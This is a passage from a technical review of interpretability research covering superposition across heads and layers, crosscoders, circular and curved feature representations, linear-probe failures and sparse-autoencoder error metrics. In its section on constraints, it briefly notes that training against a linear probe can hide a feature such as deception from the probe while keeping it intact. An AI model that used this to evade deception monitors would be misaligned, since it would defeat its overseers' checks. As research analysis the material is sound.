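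Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for superposition. In May 2026, however, Luger and colleagues at the same company wrote that they still had no confirmed example of it in a real language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together.

These positions are compatible, because several heads can share one job even when the layer has no more jobs than heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The researchers split each weight matrix into many small pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction, and trained the pieces so that only a few are needed on any token. One query piece and one key piece together make several heads attend to the previous token. Removing that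 query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend there strongly, while removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference.

The heads in this example read largely different parts of the previous token's vector, so the model may use several of them to carry more information than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues do not call this superposition, a term they reserve for layers whose heads together perform more computations than there are heads.

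### A feature built over several layers

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) argues that superposition can also extend across layers. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring layers can behave almost like two halves of one wide layer. If a computation has fewer steps than the model has layers, the model can spread one step over several layers.

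Suppose a neuron in layer 5 fires on French text and on chess, and a neuron in layer 6 fires on French text and on recipes. Each adds 1 along the same direction when it fires. A neuron in layer 7 fires only if the total exceeds 1.5. French text gives a total of 2, while chess or recipes alone give 1, so the layer 7 neuron detects French. It misfires only when chess and recipes appear together, which is rare. Neither layer 5 nor layer 6 contains a neuron for French alone, so studying either layer by itself would reveal only a neuron that fires on two unrelated topics.

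A crosscoder looks for such features by describing several layers at once. It computes one list of feature strengths f from the activations a_l of all the layers it covers, then rebuilds every layer from that list:

f = ReLU(Σ_l E_l a_l + b)

a′_l = D_l f + c_l

Training adjusts the matrices E_l and D_l and the offsets b and c_l to lower the sum of the total error over all layers and a penalty on active features. The penalty grows with how strongly each feature writes to the layers. A feature can point in a different direction in each layer but counts as the same feature because it is active on the same inputs.

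Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. It reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, although at large scales it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach a given loss. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Their directions also drifted from layer to layer, so the network did more than pass them along unchanged.

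Several layers building a feature together could produce this pattern, but Lindsey and colleagues note that one layer could also produce the feature and the next amplify it. In that case, a study of the first layer would find the feature intact. Jermyn and colleagues found that an SAE trained jointly on the heads' value vectors in layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. This result is also ambiguous, because the residual stream carries many features from layer 4 to layer 10, and describing each of them once instead of twice would save about half even if the two layers built no features together.

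Later work also suggests that crosscoder features depend on fewer layers than they appear to. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders write their features to many layers, but on average only one or two layers determine whether a feature is active. The paper's redesigned crosscoder hides random layers during training and represents its matrices more compactly. It lowered the reconstruction error by 25–50% and found features that depended on more layers. However, hiding layers rewards features that can be detected separately in several layers, so it could favour features that persist from layer to layer rather than features that several layers build together.

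### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder imitates what the MLP layers compute instead of describing the residual stream. In the notation of *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), slightly simplified, features f_k read the input to layer k and help predict the MLP outputs y of that layer and all later ones:

y′_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} D_{k→l} f_k

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined two openly available transcoders, trained on models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. Features that matched no neuron in the layer they read from generally wrote more than 80% of their output, measured by the size of their weights, to later layers. In late layers, a distinct group of features that did match a neuron wrote only about half of their output to later layers. If the transcoders describe the models correctly, the features hardest to find among a layer's neurons are also the most spread across layers.

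That condition may not hold. Shi and colleagues describe a chain of seven steps that a cross-layer transcoder replaced with features at the first layer. This is helpful if the chain only strengthens one signal, but misleading if each step computes something new. Researchers demonstrated the problem with a two-layer network built by hand to calculate "(a or b, but not both) and (c or d, but not both)". The first layer computes the expressions in brackets, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced all the outputs without any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs, which made a two-step computation look like a single step spread over two layers.

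The method also does not explain why an attention head attends where it does. To trace how features affect each other on a given text, researchers keep the model's attention patterns fixed and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output is wrong. The combined system then matches the original model exactly on that text.

### Splitting attention into smaller units

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of smaller heads that imitate its output. Each small head writes along a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replace the 32 original heads in each layer, and 128 of them are active on each token. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

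About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to work spread over several original heads. One, which predicts a repeated "you", drew almost equally on two heads of a smaller model. Others retrieve numbers in the Llama model. Given "36+62=", three small heads attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

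In automated tests on the smaller model, descriptions of the small heads were about as accurate as descriptions of SAE features, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties. But some of the complexity remains. Small heads share queries and keys in groups of 64 or 128, because giving each head its own simpler set made the imitation much worse. Most of the small heads were never active. The errors also resembled those of SAEs trained on the same layers, in both size and direction, so both methods may be missing the same part of the computation. Each replacement covers only one layer, so it would miss anything that several attention layers do together.

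Query-key attribution addresses where a head attends. If a dictionary describes the current token as features of strength f_i and an earlier token as features of strength g_j, then the head's attention score between them is approximately

Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (u_i · M v_j)

where u_i and v_j are the features' directions and M combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes. Luger and colleagues used this to explain why a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The largest term paired the vowel sound at the end of the current line with a line break after a similar sound. The sum leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to describe. It also covers one pair of tokens at a time, so it misses how earlier tokens compete for the head's attention.

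Describing a head's attention in general is much harder. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild whole attention patterns from matched pairs of simple query and key features. They struggled to get the error below about 25% of the patterns' variation without using too many features at once. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not help. Some evidence suggests that individual attention decisions are simpler. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that, for heads in a Pythia model tested on a single prompt, explaining the difference in attention between tokens generally took fewer directions after training than before.

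Bushnaq and colleagues use one method to split the weights of both attention and MLP layers into pieces. About 205 of the nearly 10,000 pieces in use were needed on a typical token. Running the model with only the needed pieces raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the full model had reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces marked as unnecessary should be removable in any combination. A brief search for the most harmful combination found moderate damage, but a search eight times as long found combinations that wrecked the model's predictions.

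Draye and colleagues showed that training can also make attention sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which describes the same kind of training, found that a task then relied on fewer heads and connections. It warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations. Fewer connections make it easier to see which tokens exchange information, but each connection can still carry many features.

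### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured superposition in attention heads and across layers in models both with and without a constraint on neurons. The existing work on heads and layers examined ordinary models, so it shows where features could go but not whether a constraint moves them there.

Researchers could start with the pairs of small SoLU and GELU models that Nanda trained from the same starting weights. They could fit the transcoder of Jermyn and colleagues to both models in a pair, with and without the restriction to one head per feature. If the restriction doubled the number of active features needed in the GELU model but quadrupled it in the SoLU model, features would appear to be spread over more heads in the SoLU model. A crosscoder could provide a similar comparison for layers if the researchers measured which layers determine each feature's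 activation as well as which layers it writes to.

Researchers could also train models with a constraint on neurons, a constraint on attention, both, or neither. *Gated Attention Blocks*, for example, proposes a modified attention layer meant to remove superposition between heads. If the constraint on neurons alone raises the loss by 0.02, the one on attention alone by 0.03, and both together by 0.05, the two parts of the network were probably not compensating for each other. If both together raise it by 0.15, that would suggest attention had been taking over computation from the neurons, although a general shortage of capacity could have the same effect.

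To separate these explanations, researchers would have to track individual features. They could choose features that have a clear neuron in the GELU model but none in the SoLU model, then find the combination of heads or layers that carries each one. They could then delete that combination and, as a control, a random one, and check whether only the first deletion harms the relevant predictions much more in the SoLU model than in the GELU model.

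## Features that are not single directions

A feature that several heads or layers share can still be a single direction in the residual stream, and researchers can read it once they find that direction. Some representations are not single directions, so a search for directions can miss or misdescribe them.

### The linear picture

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the usual assumption on a large scale when they trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Apart from some unexplained error, they write each activation vector x as

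x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

where b is a fixed offset, d_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and f_i(x) is the feature's strength, which is never negative. The sum is sparse: their largest dictionary had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

The view that each feature is a single direction combines two claims that can fail separately. In notes that Anthropic published in July 2024, Chris Olah distinguishes the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, by which he means that features present together add up and that a feature becomes stronger by scaling. He considers linear behaviour much more important. A feature whose directions form a circle is not one-dimensional, but it can still behave linearly because each point on the circle can be scaled like an ordinary feature. If linear behaviour failed,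 he writes, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret weights.

In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) disputes the broader claim that every mechanism in a network can be usefully decomposed into directions with specific functions. One counterexample would refute this claim but would not show that exceptions are common.

### Days of the week in a circle

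Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped the directions in SAE dictionaries by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in the activations rebuilt from one group, and the months did the same in those from another. They count a shape as one feature if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A circle qualifies because knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to at most two values.

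"Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" tested whether models use the circles on which they represent the days of the week. It gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's place on the circle, and replaced the rest of that token's vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did, so the position on the circle was nearly enough to determine which day the model counted from. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as random guessing would.

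The experiment doesn't establish that the models calculate by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 and converting 14 to February. When the relevant part of the activations was copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from month questions into sums produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model adds at layer 18, several layers before a circle for the answer appears. The addition does use other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers.

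The gaps between the weekdays on the circle may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing a day halfway towards its neighbour changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

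When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the representation moved towards the centre along one day's direction instead of around the circle. A linear account predicts roughly this when a feature weakens, so seven directions that happen to lie in a circle may describe the days of the week well enough. Gupta and colleagues point out that days are discrete, so their result may not apply to colours or temperatures.

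### Position in a line of text

Character counting is better evidence that a feature can be a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width, and determine whether the next word fits.

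The researchers first noticed dictionary features that were each active over a range of positions, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. They then averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

Two experiments tested whether the model uses this representation. Deleting these six dimensions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Substituting a different count in those dimensions changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

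A curve allows a comparison that a single direction does not. Suppose a model stored the current count i and the line width k as lengths along one direction. An attention head, which multiplies a query by a key, would get a score proportional to i × k. It would then score 25 characters in a line of width 100 the same as 50 characters in a line of width 50, although only the second line is full. If the model instead places both numbers on a circle, with an angle θ per character, the head can rotate one of them and get the score

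cos(θ(k − i − r))

which is highest when r characters remain. The real curve is more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate it in this way, with different offsets. They also found that the earliest heads each write a nearly straight piece of the curve, so no single head contains the count.

A linear probe would have been misleading here, because it predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.985, even though the model stores the count along a curve. The score shows that one direction tracks the count, but the heads that find the end of the line depend on the curve's other dimensions.

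### Sequences stored by size

Circles and curves can still satisfy Olah's two conditions, but *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoding that does not. Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks, which keep everything they have read in a single vector, to repeat up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks represent a token with the same direction wherever it occurs in the sequence, and the magnitude along that direction indicates its position.

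For example, let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and suppose the network scales the first three tokens by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 before adding them. The sequence B, A, B then becomes (0.1, 1.01). The network outputs B because it is the largest part, then subtracts it, which leaves (0.1, 0.01). Now A is largest, and subtracting 0.1 of A leaves only the last B. The researchers call this an onion representation. No single threshold along any direction can determine whether the second token is A, because when the third token is B, the first coordinate is 0.1 or 1.1 if the second token is A and 0 or 1 if it is B.

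Csordás and colleagues reached this explanation after two others failed for the smallest networks. They had first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. They then noticed that the gates controlling how much of each token enters the vector closed gradually. They tested each idea by editing the stored vector to swap tokens and checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence.

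| Width of network | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair of tokens | Size by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The evidence for the small networks is that editing by size is the only edit that works on them. The last column alone would not be enough, because editing by size also works on the large networks, which have linear subspaces. The small networks probably differ because they don't have room for a separate direction for each of the nearly 300 combinations of token and position. The onion needs only 30 directions, used at different sizes.

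Nobody has shown that transformers use such codes. The onion code gives access to tokens only in order, which suits repetition but few other tasks. Csordás and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that large language models might still develop something similar, since these models also have many more features than dimensions.

### A feature that a linear probe missed

A 2026 puzzle for people learning interpretability shows how an audit can fail even on a tiny network. The network classifies whether a text mentions each of eight things, including food, a country and a colour. Solvers were asked which of these eight features one 64-neuron layer did not represent linearly.

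Linear probes detected seven features almost perfectly, but the linear probe for "country" did no better than chance. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.487, where 0.5 is chance. A small nonlinear probe for "country" reached 0.987.

The layer stores "country" along nearly the same direction as "food". Texts about food lie on the positive side of zero and other texts on the negative side. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero on either side, and the rest lie further out. If country texts are at 0.5 and −0.5 and the others at 2 and −2, no linear ranking along this direction does better than chance, but squaring the position separates them. In the real layer, the squared position alone gave an AUC of 0.976. The two features were independent in the data, so a correlation between countries and food cannot explain the probe's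 result.

The classifier's final answers on countries were over 95% accurate, and its later layers receive only what this layer passes on, so they must recover the country information from it. An auditor with only linear probes might still have concluded that the layer contained no such information. The solution did not edit the squared signal to confirm that the later layers use it. Somebody chose this network as a puzzle, so it is not evidence of how common such features are.

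Linear probes can also fail on ordinary directions in a crowded layer. Shi and colleagues report that, in theoretical models, a linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the layer's width is nearly proportional to the square of the number of features active at once. Nonlinear methods that search for sparse solutions can work with a width roughly proportional to the number itself.

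### What a stronger probe proves

Using only powerful nonlinear probes would create the opposite problem, because they can find structure that the network doesn't use. Such a probe could detect country names in the raw text before the network had computed anything. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) describes a network whose two input numbers always fall on a complicated curve in its data. If the network processes the numbers independently, a probe can still find the curve in its activations, even though no computation depends on it.

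One reply to their post recommends scoring probes against controls, because otherwise a search over more and more expressive probes would reveal nothing about the model's own computation. Nonlinear probes can also miss information that is present. On the onion networks of width 64, one that had to identify all the tokens at once failed, while another that removed them layer by layer was 98% accurate. A negative result therefore rules out only the kinds of code that the probe can decode.

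### Approximating a curve with many directions

Defenders of the linear view can reply that enough directions will approximate any curve. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten features, with two or three active at a time, were enough to closely reconstruct the curve for 150 character counts.

The number of directions needed depends on how many can be active at once. If n directions point to evenly spaced places on a circle of radius 1 and only one can be active at a time, the largest error is sin(π/n). With ten directions the error can reach 0.31, and keeping it below 0.05 takes 63 directions. Far fewer are enough if neighbouring directions can be active together, because their sum can reach the points between them. For a surface with two continuous coordinates, such as hue and lightness, using one direction for each patch of the surface would take thousands of directions to reach the same accuracy. A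 penalty on active features therefore favours a larger dictionary.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curve. It can cover the curve with local features, which they call tiling, or capture it with a small fixed group of directions that together span it. In experiments with artificial data, SAEs came closest to capturing curves at an intermediate level of sparsity. With fewer active features, they split the curves among unrelated groups, and with more, they used many redundant features for each point. SAEs trained on language models mixed these solutions. The whole curve was rarely visible from a single feature, but Bhalla and colleagues recovered some curves by finding features that tended to be active together or to exclude each other.

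Directions can represent curves, but someone has to reassemble the pieces to understand the computation. Gurnee and colleagues call this work a complexity tax. They were able to avoid much of it because they already knew the curve represented a count.

Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that a network's activations may not show which features the network uses. Suppose an SAE covers a curve with 500 directions, while the network uses 100, spaced more closely on the parts that matter for its task. Both dictionaries could fit the activations well. The same can happen with ordinary features. For red and blue squares and circles, an SAE tends to learn four features, one per combination, because only one then has to be active for each input. The network may instead use colour and shape as separate features.

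Critics replied that interventions can distinguish the features a model uses from patterns in its data. The post agrees that interventions give some evidence and says its own argument is not conclusive. But an edit can work even when its direction only resembles the one the network uses, so the post recommends choosing features with information about later computation, taken from gradients, several layers or the weights.

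### Do constraints encourage such codes?

Among the studies of constrained networks described so far, only Gao and colleagues tested whether a constraint produces more circular, curved or size-based codes, and their test, which used two-valued activations, was noisy. The claims below about particular constraints are conjecture.

The effect probably depends on what the constraint limits. A top-k rule limits how many neurons are active but not how strongly, so it could favour storing two features in the levels of one neuron, as in the earlier example of French and legal text. An L1 penalty discourages this somewhat, because higher levels increase the penalty. Limiting active neurons may even discourage circular features, because seven neurons, one for each day, need only one active at a time, whereas a circle usually needs both of its coordinates. A limit on the number of weights could have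 the opposite effect, since two coordinates need fewer connections than seven neurons. In a weight-sparse transformer, the channel that tracks bracket depth carries information in the size of its activation, but there is no matched dense model to show that sparsity caused this.

Training a model against a linear probe can hide a feature from linear probes without removing it. In a follow-up to the country puzzle, the solver trained a new classifier against a linear probe that read "country" from two of the classifier's dimensions. The probe's AUC fell to 0.519, but a nonlinear probe still reached 0.974 and the classifier remained 95% accurate on countries. A developer who penalised a model whenever a linear probe detected deception would also be penalising linear readability, which neuron constraints do not do.

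## Measuring what remains unexplained

Ordinary networks also have weak activations, shared attention heads and features that are not single directions, so finding one of these in a constrained network doesn't show that the constraint caused it. To show that the constraint moved complexity elsewhere, researchers need to know how much of an ordinary network they can explain. They also need a measure of the unexplained part that is comparable between the two networks.

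### How readable are ordinary neurons?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained without interpretability constraints. One task was to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". The researchers estimated each neuron's influence on this choice from 300 sentence pairs, kept the most influential neurons, and fixed the others at their average activation. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

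Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. Faithfulness is

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_none is the value with every neuron at its average. Completeness uses the same formula but switches off the circuit and keeps everything else. If m is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron at its average, 4.8 with only the circuit and 1.2 without it, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0.

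About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. SAE features did no better. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output rather than its neurons. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger. A better way of estimating influence removed the rest of the SAEs' advantage.

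Small circuits can still be hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. But the six groups leave out the other 234 neurons. In the verb task, a circuit limited to selected connections as well as selected neurons needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

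Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B found that 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are neurons that nobody yet understands. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

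Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model that supplied much of the early evidence for polysemantic neurons. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata made ordinary architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and 99–100% of that layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. In the original model, a car feature had seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and Cammarata and Olah had assumed that later neurons read it back out. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination. Researchers who find a faint pattern in a constrained network could also wrongly assume that the network uses it.

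The 90% figure is rough. It comes from preliminary audits, and it depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on how one defines a single job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives more detailed measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. Given only a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Where a neuron fires strongly, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting it. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that really are polysemantic.

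A 2.9% increase in loss is not negligible. If the intact model's loss were 2, the increase would be 0.058, about six times the difference that corresponded to a 5% change in model size in the SoLU study. inneratom-ai also points out that the 92.2% leaves out the shared expert, which runs on every token. If its neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, even though the number of neurons rose twentyfold.

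Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to produce. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

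One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its output has one meaning, but someone who sees it fire can't tell which subject the text is about. A method that reads outputs as words may also miss contributions that no word describes. Even so, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered models about as well as trained methods.

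Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They found that neurons preserve a network's representations well but are hard to distinguish from one another by a geometric criterion, while SAE features are easier to distinguish but preserve less of the representations. However, they call any coordinate of a representation a neuron, whether or not an activation function acts on it, so their result may have little bearing on MLP neurons.

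Together, these studies weaken the claim that networks need a constraint before people can interpret single neurons. SoLU's improvement from 35% to 60% may partly reflect how little people could learn about the ordinary neurons in two minutes. The studies are much weaker evidence against constraints that reduce the number of neurons or connections a person has to follow. That number is still large, and in ordinary models it grows with model size.

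### Variance, loss and error nodes

Researchers often use "dark matter" to mean the part of a network that an interpretation method leaves unexplained. Shi and colleagues note that researchers apply the term to several quantities that are not interchangeable.

The most common measure is the variance that a reconstruction fails to explain. If x is an activation vector, x′ the SAE's reconstruction of it and x̄ the average vector, the explained share is

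1 − Σ |x − x′|² / Σ |x − x̄|²

where the sums run over many tokens. A second measure is the model's loss when the later layers receive x′ instead of x. Researchers often express it as the loss recovered:

(L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

where L_ablated is the loss after replacing the whole vector with its average, or with zeros.

These measures can disagree badly. Suppose a layer carries three independent yes-or-no signals. The first takes the values 3 and −3, so its variance is 9. The other two have a variance of 0.5 each. The three signals together determine which of eight equally common tokens comes next, and the later layers divide probability evenly among the tokens consistent with the signals they receive. The layer also adds a constant offset that the later layers depend on, so replacing the layer's vector with zeros makes them assign high probability to wrong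 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.

| What the later layers receive | Variance explained | Loss | Loss recovered, average as baseline | Loss recovered, zeros as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Strong signal only | 90% | 1.39 | 33% | 86% |
| Two weak signals only | 10% | 0.69 | 67% | 93% |
| Average vector | 0% | 2.08 | 0% | 79% |

A reconstruction that explains 90% of the variance loses two thirds of the layer's contribution, because the model can no longer choose among four tokens. Another reconstruction explains only 10% of the variance but preserves twice as much of the layer's contribution. When the baseline is zeros, even the average vector seems to recover 79% of the loss, though it carries no information about the text.

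There is similar evidence from a real model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens and used it to divide concept vectors into two parts. According to the summary by Shi and colleagues, the part that a few J-lens directions could describe held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this part for another concept's brought that concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. Shi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an SAE used 593 features for a single direction with very high variance that had no effect on the output after the first token, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's behaviour used two.

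The loss recovered can also make a reconstruction look better than it is. If a model's loss is 2 when intact, 12 with its activations replaced by zeros, and 2.5 with the reconstruction, then the reconstruction recovers 95% of the loss. But language models need a great deal of extra training compute to lower their loss by 0.5. In a comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda replied that it is difficult to find the right curve for converting loss into compute. The figures also describe SAEs from 2024, so they are better used as a warning about how large the problem can be than as an estimate for current SAEs.

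In circuit tracing, counting readable nodes can also overstate how much has been explained. To keep the model's output exact, researchers often add the SAE's error, x − x′, back into the calculation as an error node. Arora and colleagues included an error node in their SAE circuits when its influence was large enough. Suppose a circuit has 40 readable features and one error node that carries 30% of the influence on the answer. About 98% of the nodes are readable, but the error node may contain hundreds of unknown features. A better measure is the fraction of influence, summed over the paths from input to output, that passes through error nodes.

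### What the dark matter contains

The error that an SAE leaves behind is partly predictable from the original activation. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark used a linear formula to predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length.

An error can be predictable in this way for simple reasons. If an SAE reconstructs every feature at 80% of its strength, the missing 20% is a fixed fraction of the original. A feature missing from the dictionary also leaves a linearly predictable error, because its direction remains in the error whenever the feature is present. The other half of the error is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues found fewer signs of unlearned features in it, and further SAEs trained on it performed worse, but it caused a proportionate share of the increase in loss. The SAE itself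 may create some of this error, for example by activating the wrong features, in which case not all dark matter is hidden structure in the network.

A larger dictionary does not easily remove the problem. Engels and colleagues could predict a large SAE's error on a given token from a smaller SAE's error, because both had large errors on mostly the same text. Shi and colleagues found that, in experiments with artificial data, SAEs recover frequent features better than rare ones. This is a serious weakness when searching for relocated features, because rare features are the most likely to be in superposition.

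Newer SAEs explain more variance. On Wikipedia text, the best design that Hu and colleagues tested explained about 97% of the variance in two Gemma 2 models, compared with 71–76% for the larger public SAEs. Part of the difference may be because the public SAEs were trained on broader text. As the example with three signals shows, the remaining 3% could still matter a lot.

An SAE can also score well when it has learned little. In experiments described by Shi and colleagues, researchers froze parts of SAEs at their random starting values, or kept their directions close to those values, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for how well a language model could describe their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. On a harder test, which required reproducing a known change in a circuit with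 a few edits, an SAE with frozen directions did much worse than a trained one.

Chess allows a stricter test because the true position of every piece is known. In a study that Shi and colleagues review, the best SAEs scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on board reconstruction. SAEs trained on a random network scored 0.11 and 0.01, so the best SAEs had captured something real. But linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures, so the model contained far more information about the board than the SAEs revealed.

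### Scores that mistake something else for superposition

Researchers sometimes compare networks by how many SAE features they need on a typical token. A lower count may mean that features overlap less, but the SAE can also lower it by merging features. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse this using three quantities. The rate is the average number of active SAE features, and the distortion is the average squared error. To measure polysemanticity, they compare each SAE feature's direction with the true concept directions and take

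1 − (largest cosine similarity)²

then average over the SAE's features. The result is 0 if every feature matches one concept.

For example, suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1. They occur together on 40% of tokens, A alone on 5%, and B alone on 5%.

| SAE | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features for A and B, both allowed at once | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
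| Separate features, only one allowed at a time | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One feature for A and B together | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The mixed feature has lower rate and distortion than the second SAE, but it is harder to interpret. Mencattini and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if every feature in an SAE matches a single concept, rate and distortion add up to the average number of concepts present, which is 0.9 here. The mixed feature has a lower total because A and B often occur together. If they never did, allowing only one separate feature at a time would add no distortion.

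Their more general theorem is that requiring less polysemanticity can never reduce the rate needed for a given distortion. It doesn't guarantee that the rate will rise, and it applies to SAEs rather than the networks under study. But it suggests a test for scores meant to measure polysemanticity in real models, since a valid score should show the same trade-off. None of the widely used scores clearly passed this test on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. The most resource-intensive method, in which language models write and test descriptions, did worse than far simpler ones.

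The number of active features is weak evidence about a constraint's effect. For example, an SAE needed 11% fewer active features for image models with a spatial penalty. The penalty may have reduced superposition, or it may have made certain features occur together more often, so that the SAE merged them.

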